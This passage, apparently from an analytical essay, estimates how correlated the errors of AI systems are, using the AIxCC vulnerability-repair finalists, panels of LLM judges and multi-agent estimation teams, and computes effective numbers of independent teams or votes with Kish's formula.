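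The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the code of all seven systems, the organisers' database and discussions with every finalist. At least two security experts reviewed each system's code. Many of the researchers belong to Team Atlanta, which won, and others to the company that organised the contest or to two other finalists. These ties gave them unusual access, but their explanations of why Atlanta won deserve some caution.

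### Equal budgets and the same suppliers

The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in the final's 48 scored projects, which were drawn from 24 open-source programs. They wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training, which makes memorised fixes less of a concern than on SWE-bench. Teams earned points for finding an input that triggered a flaw, repairing a flaw, judging whether another tool's warning was correct, and linking related findings.

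Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Systems could reach almost nothing on the internet except approved commercial models. DARPA reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for development, which was a strong incentive to use those companies' models. Teams could bring models they had trained themselves, but only Atlanta did. About 94% of the teams' spending on models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

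The spending figures give a rough measure of sharing. Trail of Bits, a security company, spent about 97% of its model budget on Anthropic's models, while another company, Theori, spent 71% on OpenAI's. Adding up the smaller of two teams' shares for each provider gives an overlap of 30% between Trail of Bits and Theori, compared with 71% between Trail of Bits and Atlanta. Each provider sells several models, so even a full overlap would not prove that two teams used the same one.

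The organisers also took the projects from a common source, OSS-Fuzz. This Google service tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. OSS-Fuzz supplies the build instructions, the error detectors and the small drivers that pass inputs to the program. A system that relied too heavily on those defaults could fail wherever a project departed from them.

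### Overlap in the code

Before the results came out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) described "a diversity of technical approaches" among the finalists. Zhang and colleagues' tables let us check how diverse those approaches were. The table on finding vulnerabilities has 26 rows, each marking which teams used a technique.

All seven teams used three of the 26 techniques: running several fuzzers in parallel, removing duplicate findings and submitting each new finding as soon as possible. Four techniques each appeared in only one system. Atlanta used three of these: a method that works out which input would reach a new part of the program, model-written code for generating or altering inputs, and an extra fuzzer for Java. Shellphish, an academic team, used the fourth, in which a language model adds notes to the code to guide the fuzzer.

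The systems had more in common when they repaired flaws. All seven gave a model the crash report, let it search the code, and checked that the patched program compiled and no longer crashed. All seven used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Five sent their model requests through the same open-source library, LiteLLM, so a fault there could have affected all five.

For any two teams, we can divide the number of techniques both used by the number at least one used. The result is 0 if they shared no techniques and 1 if they used exactly the same ones. These figures use the 26 rows on finding vulnerabilities.

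| Pair of teams | Techniques used | Shared | Overlap | Shared if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta and Shellphish | 25 and 22 | 21 | 0.81 | 21.2 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse | 11 and 13 | 10 | 0.71 | 5.5 |
| Fuzzing Brain and 42-b3yond-6ug | 8 and 11 | 3 | 0.19 | 3.4 |

The last column shows how many techniques two teams would be expected to share if each had picked its techniques at random. For teams that used 25 and 22 of the 26 techniques, that number is about 21. Atlanta and Shellphish have the highest overlap in the table, but this shows only that both teams tried nearly every technique. The overlap between 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse is more informative, because they shared almost twice as many techniques as expected by chance. Both relied on fuzzing to find flaws and did not build agents to write inputs that trigger them.

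The numbers also depend on how finely the table divides the techniques. Some rows are subtypes of others, such as two ways of using a model to write starting inputs for the fuzzer. If we count only the 11 main techniques, the three overlaps become 0.91, 0.86 and 0.33.

A more serious problem is that every row counts equally. Fuzzing Brain and 42-b3yond-6ug, with an overlap of 0.19, shared only the three universal techniques, but one of those was parallel fuzzing. When Zhang and colleagues ran parallel fuzzing alone, with no language model, it found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. Teams can also have the same mark for quite different work. Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish all described the format of valid inputs to help their fuzzers, but each did so differently.

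Anyone can measure overlap in code before the contest starts and use it to decide where to look for shared failures. But to convert that overlap into the ρ in Kish's formula, we would also need to know how much each technique contributed. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this by removing techniques one at a time, which would have been very expensive.

### What the totals say about correlation

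The study charts which team found each vulnerability, but DARPA has not yet officially released the underlying competition data. The published totals still limit the possible values of the correlation.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the finalists together found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and repaired 43. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), also gives a total of 70, but the study analyses only 63. The number of correct repairs in the table below is calculated from the study's submission counts and accuracy rates.

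| Team | Final score | Vulnerabilities found | Correct repairs | Spent on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $600 |

Of the 70 vulnerabilities, 16 were not found by any team. All seven teams can have found at most one in common, because Lacrosse found only one. The other six can have had at most 28 in common. The number found by only one team could be anywhere from 0 to 22.

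These limits are wide, but they rule out independence if all the vulnerabilities were equally hard. If seven teams with these totals were independent, all seven would have missed about one vulnerability in 70, and the number of teams that found each vulnerability would have had a variance of about 1.5. The actual variance is between 2.6, if three or four teams found each discovered vulnerability, and 7.0, if the finds were as concentrated as the totals allow. The design effect is therefore between 1.8 and 4.8, and the average correlation between teams is between 0.13 and 0.63. For the average number of vulnerabilities found, the seven teams are equivalent to between 1.5 and 3.9 independent teams.

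We can also set limits on phi for a single pair of teams. Atlanta found 43 vulnerabilities and 42-b3yond-6ug found 41, but all the teams together found only 54, so the two must have shared at least 43 + 41 − 54 = 30. Phi is therefore at least 0.29 and at most 0.94. Atlanta spent about 27 times as much on models as 42-b3yond-6ug, which used them to find flaws only in minor roles such as writing starting inputs, so their common base models are unlikely to be the main reason for the overlap.

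The lower limit may be too high, however. The finalists also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted, and some of these may be in the teams' totals but not in the 70. If four of each team's finds were unplanted, phi could be as low as 0.08, and the limits on the average correlation would fall too.

Difficulty could account for much of the rest. A null model needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the finalists' results, and the fuzzing test provides one. Of the 29 planted vulnerabilities that fuzzing alone missed, the finalists together found 22 and missed seven. If the study's 63 vulnerabilities are all among DARPA's 70, the finalists missed between 9 and 16 of the 63. Fuzzing also missed seven of those, so it can find the other two to nine.

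Zhang and colleagues trace most such misses to practical problems. Some projects did not follow the usual OSS-Fuzz setup, and some used too much disk space. Certain flaws appeared only after repeated runs, so systems that checked each crash only once discarded valid findings. One flaw required a different error detector from the usual one, and only Trail of Bits handled it.

### Crashes that look like independence

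The final also tested whether the systems would keep running, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Trail of Bits stopped gaining ground after the third of the contest's seven phases and Theori after the fourth. The likely trigger for both was a project that was based on the network analysis program Wireshark and needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system stopped working after its main computer ran out of memory.

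The other four systems stayed active but also had faults. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in its submission code, which is why it has only three correct repairs despite finding 41 vulnerabilities. Atlanta's system kept sending status messages that showed it was running, but it failed on every challenge from POI, a Java project with seven planted vulnerabilities.

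Several other teams found flaws in POI. In a solve matrix, Atlanta's zeros would suggest that those teams' methods found flaws that Atlanta's could not. The zeros would also lower Atlanta's correlation with those teams and raise the effective number of teams, even though a working copy of Atlanta's system might have found the same flaws.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two teams run exact copies of a program that can solve 50 of 100 tasks. The tasks arrive in two equal batches, and the program can solve 25 in each.

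| What happens | Solved by each team | Union | Phi | Effective number for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both run throughout | 50 and 50 | 50 | 1 | 1.0 |
| One crashes after the first batch | 50 and 25 | 50 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| Each misses a different batch | 25 and 25 | 50 | −0.33 | 3.0 |
| Both crash after the first batch | 25 and 25 | 25 | 1 | 1.0 |

Kish's formula counts two copies of one program as three independent teams when each copy misses a different batch. Together, the two copies achieve no more than one working copy would have.

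If systems crash at the same time, the error can go the other way. Two unrelated programs that each have an even chance of solving any task would have a phi of 0. If both stop after the first batch, they share 50 failures that have nothing to do with the tasks, and their phi rises to 0.33. Trail of Bits and Theori may be a real example, if the Wireshark project did stop both systems.

Crashes can also inflate the effective number for coverage by weakening the average team, so that more such teams are needed to match what all the teams found together. On average, the seven finalists each found 41% of the 70 vulnerabilities, and together they missed 23%. If all the vulnerabilities were equally hard, 2.8 independent teams of average strength would have missed the same share. Without Lacrosse, which crashed and found one vulnerability, the average rises to 48% and the effective number falls to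 about 2.2. Including Lacrosse therefore seems to add about half an independent team.

A fixed standard of comparison avoids this. The finalists' combined coverage equaled that of about 1.5 independent teams as strong as Atlanta, with or without Lacrosse. We can also leave out the three teams with the worst stability problems. The remaining four teams each found 50% of the vulnerabilities on average and together found between 43 and 54, so their effective number for coverage is between 1.4 and 2.1 teams of their own average strength. The four teams' smaller faults and the effect of difficulty still influence these figures.

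A better comparison would cover only the phases when all the teams' systems were running. The organisers assigned projects to phases without any intended pattern, so the early projects were not deliberately easier. But the published totals do not break down each team's finds by phase. A comparison limited to the early phases would also leave out Wireshark, which contained 12 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and did not appear until the third phase.

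With the full data, an evaluator could mark a task as not attempted, rather than zero, when a system was down, and calculate phi only from tasks both teams attempted. This requires good records of what each system was doing, but the finalists chose which logs to send to the organisers. Atlanta's trouble with POI also shows that a status message is poor evidence of a real attempt.

Crashes should count when the goal is to repair flaws, since that depends on the whole system, but not when the goal is to measure what the base models can do, since a crash is then a failed measurement. For repairing flaws, a second copy of the same system is useful if it is likely to keep running when the first crashes.

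### Two repair agents under laboratory conditions

Zhang and colleagues also ran two repair agents outside the contest, where they had more control over the conditions: Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, one of the eight repair agents in Atlanta's system. They ran each agent three times on all 63 planted vulnerabilities and counted a vulnerability as repaired if any run repaired it, to reduce the effect of random variation between runs.

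Claude Code repaired 33 of the vulnerabilities and MultiRetrieval 31. Together they repaired 36, so both must have repaired 33 + 31 − 36 = 28. Phi is

(28/63 − 33/63 × 31/63) / √(33/63 × 30/63 × 31/63 × 32/63) = 0.75,

and the two agents are worth 1.14 independent ones for their average score. That is above the whole range of 0.13 to 0.63 for the finalists' finds, although the two figures are not directly comparable, because one concerns repairs and the other discovery. Some of the 0.75 must also come from difficulty, since both agents did well on textbook flaws with standard fixes.

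The numbers would have been much higher if the researchers had relied on automatic tests. Claude Code's patches passed the tests for 53 vulnerabilities and MultiRetrieval's for 57, but human reviewers rejected 20 and 26 of them, respectively. Many of the rejected patches stopped the crash without correcting its cause. The finalists relied on similar automatic checks during the contest, so their systems could accept the same kinds of bad repair.

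The two agents repaired 36 vulnerabilities in the laboratory, including nine that no finalist repaired in the contest. MultiRetrieval, which Atlanta ran in the contest, could have repaired one of the nine, a vulnerability in Wireshark. But Atlanta allowed its repair agents only 30 minutes per vulnerability, and building Wireshark took up most of that time.

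## Panels of AI judges

Developers often use language models to judge whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. Because any single model has quirks, they may ask several models the same question and take the majority verdict. As with the number of teams, it is easy to misread the number of judges, because nine matching verdicts look like nine independent pieces of evidence.

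Verdicts from AI judges are cheap, at about a dollar per thousand in one of the studies below. Researchers can therefore have a whole panel judge thousands of items, calculate its effective number of independent judges with a margin of error, and vary the prompt while keeping the model fixed, or vary the model while keeping the prompt fixed. They can rarely do any of this with contests and leaderboards.

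The values do not carry over directly to elicitation. Several wrong judges can outvote a right one, but one elicitation team's success counts even if every other team fails. Judges also usually choose from two or three options, so a guess is often right, whereas a team will almost never find a working patch by guessing. The judge studies are more useful for comparing the causes of overlap than for supplying a value of ρ.

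### Nine judges and a thousand questions

The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, had two models from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the correct one. The test used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, a third from each of three levels of human disagreement.

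The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the mean phi between their errors was 0.391, and Kish's formula gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

A bootstrap over the items gave a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The interval is narrow because there were many items, but it applies only to these nine judges. The effective number for a different nine could fall outside it.

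All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been right on about 29 items and all wrong on practically none. On 29 of the 51 items they all got wrong, the nine judges also chose the same wrong label, so 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

To measure the effect of this dependence on the panel, the study simulated judges that kept their own patterns of error but voted independently. The simulated majority was right on about 94% of the items. The real majority was right on 72.0%, a gap of 22.0 percentage points (19.5 to 24.1). The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%.

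The study then repeated the exercise on three more sets of 1,000 items each. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains an observation, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two AI answers.

| Dataset | Mean phi | Effective votes (95% interval) | Panel correct | Best judge correct | Gap to independent voting |
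|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 (2.07–2.31) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 (2.21–2.51) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 (2.32–2.69) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 (1.83–2.20) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 6.8 points |

The effective number of votes barely changes, but the gap shrinks by two thirds. RewardBench has the fewest effective votes but also the smallest gap, because a panel that is right 93% of the time can't have lost much accuracy. The effective number of votes for an average is therefore a poor guide to how many verdicts a panel will get wrong.

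Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because nobody can pick the best judge without knowing the correct labels. But knowing the labels did not consistently improve the panel's accuracy. The optimal weights for the estimated correlations raised it from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI, probably because of errors in the estimates.

### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

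*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* concludes that shared difficulty explains little of the gap. To account for difficulty, the simulation sorted the items into three equal groups by how much the hundred people disagreed, and gave each judge separate error rates in each group. This explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. With ten groups, the figure rose to 13.5%, and across the datasets it ranged from 13% to 34%.

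A second test shuffled each judge's errors among the items within a group. This keeps the judges' error rates and the differences between groups, but breaks any other link between the judges. The mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

Both tests measure an item's difficulty by how much people disagree about it. Models may struggle with different items, such as sentence pairs that people find easy but every model wrongly labels as contradictions. These judges chose the contradiction label too often. Only 16.5% of the MNLI items were contradictions, but wrongly choosing that label accounted for about half of the cases in which all nine judges failed.

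Differences in how difficult items are for models could be enough to explain the correlation between the judges' errors. Suppose, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, that the nine judges err independently on any given item, and that each item has its own probability of error, drawn from a beta distribution. To produce a phi of 0.391 with an average error rate of 32.5%, those probabilities need a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. All nine judges would then be right on about 288 items and wrong on about 47, close to the actual 290 and 51. The three groups based on human disagreement capture a standard deviation of only about 11 points, so they would miss most of this variation in difficulty if it exists.

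The close fit, calculated from the published figures, does not rule out a flaw that all nine models picked up from similar training data. Such a flaw would produce the same counts if it affected some items more than others. Jo and colleagues' warning about null models also applies, since an item that nine similar models get wrong will look difficult whatever the reason for their errors.

The differences between pairs of judges are more informative than the average. If all the judges found the same items hard, any two with similar error rates should be about equally correlated. But phi ranged from 0.161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.603 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a sampling error of only about 0.03. Scout's errors were not simply erratic, because they had a correlation of 0.435 with Llama 4 Maverick's. One scale of difficulty for all models can't easily produce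 this pattern, so some judges must share something that the others do not. Difficulty could still account for most of the average correlation.

Two other results in the study are weaker evidence against difficulty than they appear, for the same reason. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. This rules out ambiguity as the main cause, but items that are clear to people may still confuse models. The study also estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, using simulated panels made by drawing ten of the hundred human labels at random for each item. These labels are independent given the item, so the estimate reflects only how difficult the items are for people and would not detect bad habits that people share.

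The nine judges' errors fail to cancel whether the cause is items that are hard for every model or a flaw the judges share, so someone relying on the panel's verdicts can ignore the cause. It matters to someone considering a tenth judge. A new model from another developer will also fail on items that are hard for every model, but if the nine share a flaw, a model without it could help a great deal.

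### Sharing a model, a prompt or a developer

Two judges are most alike when they are the same model given the same prompt twice. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven models judged ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. The researchers calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers.

On the 150 items of the easier question set, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more ratings would hardly help. The effective number for Qwen3-1.7B with the standard prompt would rise from 1.81 with ten ratings to 1.89 with twenty and 1.99 with an unlimited number.

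No information passes from one rating to the next, so this correlation arises because the model is more likely to err on some items than on others. The researchers also had the models rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. Among the six models they could check, these ratings explained less than 15% of the excess variation for four and no more than 35% for the other two. A model's difficulty ratings would therefore be a poor basis for a null model.

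*SynthAVE*, a study from Amazon, combined seven models, each from a different developer, with three prompts to make 21 judges. The judges read descriptions of 12,726 products, in four languages, and decided whether the text supported a claim about the product, such as its colour. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The study reports no margin of error for that figure.

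Each family supplied only one model, so the study's within-family correlation of 0.53 is between judges using the same model with different prompts. The correlation between different models was 0.34. By Kish's formula, three prompts for one model count as 1.46 independent votes, while three models with one prompt each count as about 1.79. On average, one judge was right on 88.0% of the products, one model with three prompts on 89.9%, and three models with one prompt each on 91.8%.

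The 0.34 is an average over all 189 pairs of judges with different models, of which 63 pairs used the same prompt and 126 used different ones. We therefore can't tell from it how much two judges have in common because they share a prompt. The researchers plan to release every judge's verdicts, so someone could calculate the average for each group separately.

The scoring is also somewhat circular. The product descriptions were synthetic and came with labels. The researchers accepted a label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. A mistake shared by the label and most of the judges would count as correct, which overstates the panel's accuracy and probably lowers the measured correlation. The effect seems modest, since an expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned only 3%.

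None of the 100 unanimous verdicts in that check were wrong, and the full panel was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best judge. On MNLI, a panel with nearly the same effective number was wrong on 9% of its unanimous verdicts and barely matched its best judge. A panel's reliability evidently depends on the task as well as on the correlation.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also varied the prompt, but gave all nine judges the same new prompt each time. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Having the judges reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. These results show that the overlap was not specific to one prompt, but not what would happen if each judge had a different prompt.

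Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated in that panel. The two OpenAI models had a phi of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for models from different developers. With only two same-developer pairs, the estimate is rough, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. When the study kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than all nine had together. Kim and colleagues likewise found that a common developer explains only a small part of the agreement between models, so choosing one judge per company does not reliably give independent opinions.

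### A prompt effect found by accident

The most direct evidence about shared prompts comes from a study of estimation rather than judging. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers from teams of 2 to 30 copies of one model and measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1.

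They split each error into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its extra error on this question + the remainder for this answer.

All the copies share the first two parts of the error, so averaging removes only the third. For the median model, the part tied to the question made up 91% of the variance in its errors, and thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The average of thirty answers had an error 1.7% lower than a single copy's. It would have been at least 74% lower if the answers had been unbiased on each question.

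For a given question, separate answers from the same model with the same prompt should be independent. To check this, Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average error on each question and correlated what remained. Some teammates' errors were still correlated, by up to 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. This was because some models had run with two versions of the prompt, and all members of a team had received the same version. Subtracting a separate average for each run reduced the correlation to between −0.01 and 0.03.

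In six of the models, these differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variance in error, much less than the question did. Comparing teammates revealed this effect only because the prompt changed between runs. Likewise, if every elicitation team uses the same scaffold, comparing the teams won't reveal the scaffold's effect on their errors.

The researchers also gave each member of a five-model team a different prompt template for breaking a question into steps. The team's error fell by 4.6%, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing six such changes. Mixing five models of similar accuracy worked better, with 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models. But the mixed team was not clearly better than a team made up only of its best model.

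The table sets out the correlations by what the two judges or estimators share.

| What they share | Task | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Checking answers against a reference | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| Model and usually prompt | Fermi questions | 0.91 |
| Model but not prompt | Checking claims about products | 0.53 |
| Prompt but usually not developer | Comparing sentences (MNLI) | 0.39 |
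| Neither model nor, in most pairs, prompt | Checking claims about products | 0.34 |
| Usually prompt but not model | Fermi questions | 0.59 |

We can subtract one row from another only when both come from the same study, because the tasks otherwise differ too much. Sharing a model raises the correlation by about 0.19 in the product study and 0.32 in the Fermi study. In both studies, the correlation is still well above zero when the models are different.

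### A scaling law for teams of agents

Kish's formula assumes that the correlation stays the same as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a version in which it can fall. They named it after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments are a classic example of people achieving less per head in larger groups. For a team of n agents, the correlation is

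ρ(n) = c × n^(−β),

and the effective number is n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ(n)], as before. The parameter c sets the overall level of correlation, and β sets how quickly it falls as agents join.

If β is zero, the correlation is constant and the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between zero and one, the effective number keeps growing, but ever more slowly, roughly as n^β / c. If β is one or more, it eventually grows in proportion to team size. For example, with c = 0.34, thirty agents are equivalent to 5.8 independent ones if β is 0.25, and to 2.8 if β is zero.

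The researchers apply the law to two quantities. The first is the variety of the team's answers. They calculate the entropy H of the answers in bits and use 2^H as the effective number, which is 1 if everyone agrees, 2 if the team splits evenly between two answers, and n if all n answers differ. The second is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures, which the rest of this subject depends on.

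The variety of agents' answers can differ widely from the number of independent agents they are worth for correctness. Suppose the answer to a problem is 7, and five agents say 12, 15, 19, 22 and 40. Their variety is five, but they are all wrong, and if they always fail together, they are worth one agent for correctness. Now suppose that five excellent agents with no connection to each other all say 7. Their variety is one, even though they are independent.

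This happened with GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems. Teams of agents using Qwen2.5-7B answered, then revised their answers twice. Before revising, agents saw each other's answers in some teams and only their own in others. With thirty agents, the variety was about 1.8 in teams that shared answers and about 6 in teams that didn't. For correctness, both kinds of team had a β near zero and so a fixed ceiling. Accuracy rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28% in both. The extra variety in teams that didn't share answers came mostly from a wider range of wrong answers.

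Agreement can also increase without any gain in accuracy. In the Fermi study, teammates who saw each other's estimates soon converged. The typical spread within a team of five fell by 93%, but the part of the error tied to the question hardly changed. How closely teammates agreed at the end was almost no help in judging how close they were to the right answer.

A value of c based on the variety of answers is hard to interpret for strong models, because copies that are usually right will usually agree even if their errors are unrelated. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning had a c of 1.00, which would make any number of copies equivalent to one, but the model also answered 87% of the questions correctly by itself.

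Bertalanič and Fortuna's estimates suggest that mixing models from different families raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, though they report that mixing is the only change they tested that escapes it. In teams that combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, c for the variety of answers fell from 0.85 to 0.54 on MMLU-Hard and the ceiling rose from about 1.2 to 1.9, but β stayed near zero.

The law may be most useful for planning. The researchers fitted it to teams of two, three and five agents, then predicted the variety of answers in teams of up to thirty. The average error was 5% to 12%, depending on the model family. Kish's formula with a constant correlation was off by 7% to 14%, so the second parameter helps a little, mainly when β is well above zero. These predictions assume that later agents resemble the first few. A pilot with five copies of one scaffold could suggest how little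 another 25 copies would add, but it could not predict how much a team that wrote its own scaffold would contribute.
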